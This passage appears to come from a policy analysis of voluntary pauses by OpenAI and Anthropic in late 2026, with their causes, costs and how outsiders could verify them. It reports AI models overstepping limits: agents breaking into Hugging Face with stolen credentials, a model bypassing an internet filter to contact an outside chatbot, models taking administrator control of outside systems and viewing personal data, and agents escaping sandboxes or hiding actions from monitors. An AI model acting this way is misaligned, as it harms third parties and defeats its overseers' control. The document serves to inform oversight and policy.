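Other critics suspected the companies of acting in their own interest. Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, questioned the motives behind the campaign for pacing and warned that fragmented regulation could complicate AI security. Amodei acknowledged that people had long accused Anthropic of hype and of trying to capture its regulators. The suspicion is understandable, because a company with the best model benefits if the law prevents others from overtaking it, and a large company can afford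 auditors and evaluators more easily than a small one. Amodei said that companies could pace development without losing their commercial advantage, but that will not reassure a competitor who wants to catch up.

How much the leaders would benefit depends on the kind of limit. Limiting how fast every developer may improve would preserve the leader's position. A cap on capability, which Pachocki proposed, would protect the leader less because the others could catch up once it reached the cap, at least until the cap was raised. Amodei also supports stricter state laws and full liability, which would cost Anthropic money, so it seems less likely that he mainly wants to protect the company from competition. His plan to pace the whole frontier is more open to that criticism. Congress could address it by applying the limits only to the most capable models, leaving smaller developers free to approach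 that level.

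## July to December 2026: laboratories that paused on their own

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic asked for a slowdown that everyone would join, and each also stopped some of its own work while its rivals carried on. These pauses are the first direct evidence of what happens to a frontier laboratory that stops alone, although nearly all of them were partial and most lasted only weeks. The suspension of two Anthropic models in June was not voluntary, because the government ordered it, according to the headline of Gonio AI's *US government orders Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 access* (2026).

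### OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI described a small pause in its post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*. The company had been making limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, and the model had failed in ways that the usual tests had not caught. OpenAI suspended access to the model and used the failures to design new tests.

A day later, OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet.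 The company restored a more limited way to execute code fairly quickly, then decided case by case what else could resume.

OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It did not announce any halt to pretraining, and customers kept access to existing models. OpenAI then resumed smaller runs under stricter controls but delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Some small experimental runs were still on hold in September.

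On 7 August OpenAI announced a second reason to slow down in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It could not rule out that Astra, its next flagship model, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework. It slowed Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, as the framework required, and told the White House that the release would be late, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI continued the work on Astra that met the new security rules, and moved safety research into the secure systems first. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that no frontier laboratory had publicly slowed a model over cyber risks before.

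OpenAI therefore acted on the kind of written promise that critics had expected companies to abandon, and it did not use the framework's exception for careless rivals. But it released Astra less than a month later, in early September. Outsiders cannot calculate how long the delay was because OpenAI had never announced an earlier release date.

OpenAI wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Forkast reports that on 18 August Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of safety and alignment, said "We are very far from everything running back to normal." Some of the slowdown will also continue after the pause. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring needs about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. If all of a project's work were monitored, the same chips would get about a sixth less done, which over a year is equivalent to losing two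 months. The monitoring may therefore end up delaying OpenAI's research more than the two-week pause did.

### The September pause and the shelved release

Under the August rules, staff had to stop a run if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). On 20 September, an internal model that was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog got past a weak internet filter and asked an outside chatbot for help without authorisation. The new monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. But an expected automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about another two and a half hours, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026).

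OpenAI then paused much more than it had in August. The halt lasted 11 days, and Press Trust of India reported that it covered training, evaluation and tool use for the company's most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. The company announced this only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

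OpenAI used the pause to have teams of agents attack its own research systems, with code and hints from its researchers. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's settings, which let them escape their restricted environments, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these problems and reported finding no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. It considered its protections good enough to resume training but admitted that future models might find other gaps.

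Eleven days was long enough to find and close particular holes, but far too short to make progress on alignment theory. The September escape also shows the limits of a short pause. OpenAI had spent August isolating its research systems and expanding its monitoring, and within a month another model reached the internet.

While the September pause was still in force, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. KTVU reports that its researchers had raised safety concerns and that the company wanted a better balance between the model's capability and its unauthorised behaviour. According to Reuters, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. On 1 September, OpenAI had praised the original Astra for staying within its scope. It reported that in tests that tempted models to attack nearby computer systems instead of solving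 their assigned task, its previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so 56 per cent of the time and Astra never did. The improvement apparently did not carry over reliably to the next version, so a developer cannot assume that safety work done during one pause will be enough for the model that follows.

### What Anthropic held back

Anthropic's first and longest delay was to its Mythos model, which it withheld from general release from February to June 2026 while continuing to sell other Claude models. In April, it called Mythos too dangerous for the public. According to the software blog Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" because of the delay.

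This delay in selling a model did not require Anthropic to stop training. A company can lose customers by withholding a model yet keep its research lead, particularly if its own staff can use the model. Amodei's figure is therefore hard to compare with the months a company would lose by halting training. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company and sometimes doesn't, and that in some cases other pressures force its decision.

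Anthropic also had incidents like OpenAI's that summer. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that four of its models reached real computer systems during tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours, because an error had left the test environment connected to the internet. One model found a stored password, took administrator control of an outside organisation's system and looked at somebody's personal data. Anthropic suspended some cybersecurity evaluations and stopped using its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. In a post of 31 August, it said this pause was several weeks long.

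The delay announced on 30 November had no such trigger. Amodei moved the pretraining of Anthropic's next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". He called the six-week delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only an eighth to a quarter of a 6 to 12 month lead over Chinese developers.

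Anthropic may not lose the full six weeks, because it can still improve existing models through post-training, run smaller experiments and use the chips for other work until January.

*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic also adopted an experimental rule that it will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making future models more capable. Research on alignment, security and safety is exempt. The wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require, and it slows research only slightly. If a new model let researchers work 20 per cent faster than its predecessor, waiting two weeks to use it would delay progress by a little over two days, because staff could keep using the older model. The main benefit may be that safety researchers get two weeks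 to study the new model before it starts helping to build the next one.

| Pause | What prompted it | What stopped | What continued | How long | Who outside could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos | Fear of misuse | General release | Sales of other models | February to June | Customers could see that it was not on general sale |
| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face attack | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Other research and existing products | Two weeks, or until 28 August for the largest run | Nobody identified |
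| OpenAI, Astra | Possible Critical cyber capability | Astra's release and any work below the new security standard | Astra work that met the standard | Release in early September | The White House knew of the delay |
| Anthropic, summer | Models reaching real systems during tests | Some cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Other training | Several weeks | Nobody identified |
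| OpenAI, September | A model reaching the internet | Training and internal use of the most capable models | Existing products | 11 days | Nobody identified |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour in tests | Public release | Existing products | No date given | Customers could see that it was not on sale |
| Anthropic, next model | A wish for stronger safeguards | Start of pretraining | Smaller research and product releases | At least six weeks | Nobody identified |
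| Anthropic, 14-day rule | Each new frontier model | Its use in capabilities research | Safety work, and research with older models | 14 days each time | Nobody identified |

### What rivals released in the meantime

Competitors kept releasing models throughout. By June, when Anthropic stopped holding Mythos back, METR was already measuring GPT-5.6 Sol. The ARC Prize Foundation published test results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, three days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack. While OpenAI's largest training run was on hold, xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, according to 9to5Mac, and DeepSeek released an experimental version of its V4 Flash on 21 August, according to Bloomberg. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on the third day of OpenAI's September pause. According to 9to5Google, Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, the day before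 that pause ended, but restricted access at first.

OpenAI's rivals did not wait for it to resume before releasing these models, but the releases are not evidence that any rival sped up because OpenAI had stopped. Companies prepare a flagship model for months, so most of the work on each one must have come before the pause. Anthropic may not have known about the September pause when it released Opus 5.5, since OpenAI did not publish its account of the incident until 25 September.

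OpenAI did not obviously fall behind either. It released Astra within a few weeks of its August pause, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, lists Astra's impressive quality among the reasons Anthropic struggled that summer. He thought Anthropic had the best available model again with Opus 5.5, and in late October he was already waiting for version 6.2 of Astra. The lead was therefore changing about as quickly as the pauses began and ended. When it changes that often anyway, the effect of two lost weeks of training is very hard to see.

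The extra months of a longer delay may also prevent less harm. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that models anyone can download trail closed ones by only about four months. Anthropic held Mythos back for roughly that long. If the estimate applies to dangerous abilities too, withholding a model for much longer would mainly give defenders time to fix their software.

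### What investors heard, and what the money shows

Anthropic told investors about its pretraining delay before it told the public. In the prospectus it filed on 26 October, ahead of its stock market listing, the company said it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to protect its weights and other intellectual property from theft. It warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, NDTV reports. It also told investors that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less constrained rivals, according to Yeni Şafak.

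Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show that Anthropic expected a large loss. The rest of the prospectus gives it more weight. More than 80 per cent of the previous quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak. Wang and Soni (2026) report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that the company also described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier. A company that depends this much on new models has a strong reason not to delay them. Anthropic has also committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which it must pay for whether or not it is training models.

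Mowshowitz read the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own but would limit the pace of frontier development only if the rest of the industry did too. The pretraining delay is consistent with that reading, since a company can postpone one training run for security reasons without agreeing to develop AI more slowly in general.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on 30 November, to $106.45. Tech Trenches points out that MSCI, which compiles widely followed share indexes, was adding Anthropic to them at that day's close, which forces funds that track the indexes to buy the stock. The delay had also been public for five weeks, so the price may already have reflected it. The rise therefore doesn't show that investors reward pauses, though it does count against the idea that announcing a short pause would frighten them away.

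The revenue figures are even weaker evidence of the cost. Anthropic's growth slowed from 145 per cent in the second quarter to 45 per cent in the third, when its revenue was $16.8 billion. These rates imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, so quarterly revenue rose by roughly $6.9 billion and then $5.2 billion. Some of the slowdown could come from Anthropic's restraint, but Mowshowitz gives several other explanations, including unpopular versions of Opus, customers' objections to how Anthropic retains data from its Fable model, and a seasonal dip in use. OpenAI and others did better in the same quarter, although OpenAI had paused more publicly. Prices were also falling across the industry. OpenAI had cut its prices by a factor of five in July, and Anthropic cut the price of Opus by 20 per cent in September.

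The postponed pretraining was due to start in November, so postponing it cannot explain a slowdown that ended in September. The delay will reduce revenue only when the resulting model reaches customers late. If all of Anthropic's growth depends on new models and the delay pushes everything back by the full six weeks, revenue would be about 16 per cent lower than without the delay until the company made up the time. This assumes that revenue would otherwise have kept growing by 45 per cent a quarter. The true loss is probably smaller, because Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and could keep selling them.

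OpenAI's listing is a reason to treat companies' explanations with some care. Altman said on 12 September that the company would not go public in 2026 because this was an "ill-advised moment", given everything happening with safety. But Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* notes that OpenAI had already indicated it was unlikely to be ready before 2027.

### Whether a pause nobody can see should count

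Tech Trenches gives several reasons to be sceptical of Anthropic's delay. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. Anthropic decides when its security and alignment are good enough and which research counts as safety work under the 14-day rule. It has not said that anyone will check the two weeks or publish a record of how its staff used the new model. Its products went on sale as usual, and it announced the delay 11 days after its stock market debut.

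Some of this criticism is too harsh. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The argument about timing is also weak, because Anthropic had so many launches and financing events in 2026 that nearly any safety announcement would have fallen close to one. An 11-day or six-week pause is not necessarily for show, since it may be meant to fix a particular weakness.

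The complaint about checking is harder to answer, and it also applies to OpenAI, which restarted training three weeks before telling the public, after deciding for itself that its safeguards were sufficient. David Manheim had warned in 2023 that outsiders could not tell whether a company that announced a pause had really stopped, and this was still mostly true three years later.

The companies can reply that they now admit outside researchers who might be able to check on them. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought that around 80 per cent of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. In a pilot review at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, found several weaknesses, including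 one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards.

These reviews produced information that the companies might not have volunteered, but they did not certify a pause. METR's visit to Anthropic ended before the postponed pretraining was due to start, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR and Redwood had not verified OpenAI's fixes. An embedded evaluator could quite easily confirm when a large training run began. That would show whether Anthropic had delayed its pretraining, but not whether its safeguards were good enough to end the delay.

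Anthropic reported in September that about 6 per cent of its research computing power went to safety in a sample week in July. If that share stayed the same during a pause, the six weeks would add little safety research. The gain would have to come from the security work and from moving people and chips to alignment.

### Whether anyone slowed because another did

Supporters of pausing first hope that rivals will follow. Each pause in 2026 came soon after some event at another company, which could suggest that rivals did follow, but the timing alone doesn't show this.

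The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI announced its August pause days after Anthropic had argued that Anthropic's safeguards were strong enough that it did not need to slow down. Anthropic had backed this argument with a 186-page risk report. OpenAI was therefore not following Anthropic when it paused, and it cited the Hugging Face attack and Astra's abilities as its reasons. Two weeks later Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk training environments, which it attributed to break-ins by its own models. That pause may already have begun when Anthropic argued that it did not need to slow down.

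OpenAI's disclosure in July may well have influenced Anthropic in a different way, by prompting it to look for similar failures. Nine days after the disclosure, Anthropic announced that it had reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. If the disclosure did prompt that review, Anthropic's partial pause came from what the review found.

OpenAI's September pause began eight days after Altman agreed with Amodei that the industry needed to pace frontier development, but the escape on 20 September is enough to explain the pause. Likewise, Anthropic published its November delay on the same day as OpenAI's proposal to limit superintelligence, but it had already disclosed the delay in October. Google and Meta also reported that their models had broken into other companies' systems. Meta delayed a Muse model too, but Zuckerberg presented this as an alternative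 to a joint slowdown.

The best example of one laboratory copying another is a promise about inspection. Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators, and Altman matched him the same day. The promise demanded less of a laboratory than stopping a training run, which probably made it easier to match.

No rival copied the pauses, but this is weaker evidence against stopping first than it may seem, because OpenAI and Anthropic gave their rivals little chance to respond. OpenAI revealed its two-week August pause after it had ended, and its 11-day September pause when it was nearly half over. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that restraint can hardly spread if rivals learn of it too late to react. Neither company made its pause conditional on rivals joining, which Geoffrey Irving had proposed. OpenAI restarted after fixing its own systems, and Anthropic plans to restart when it is satisfied with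 its own safeguards.
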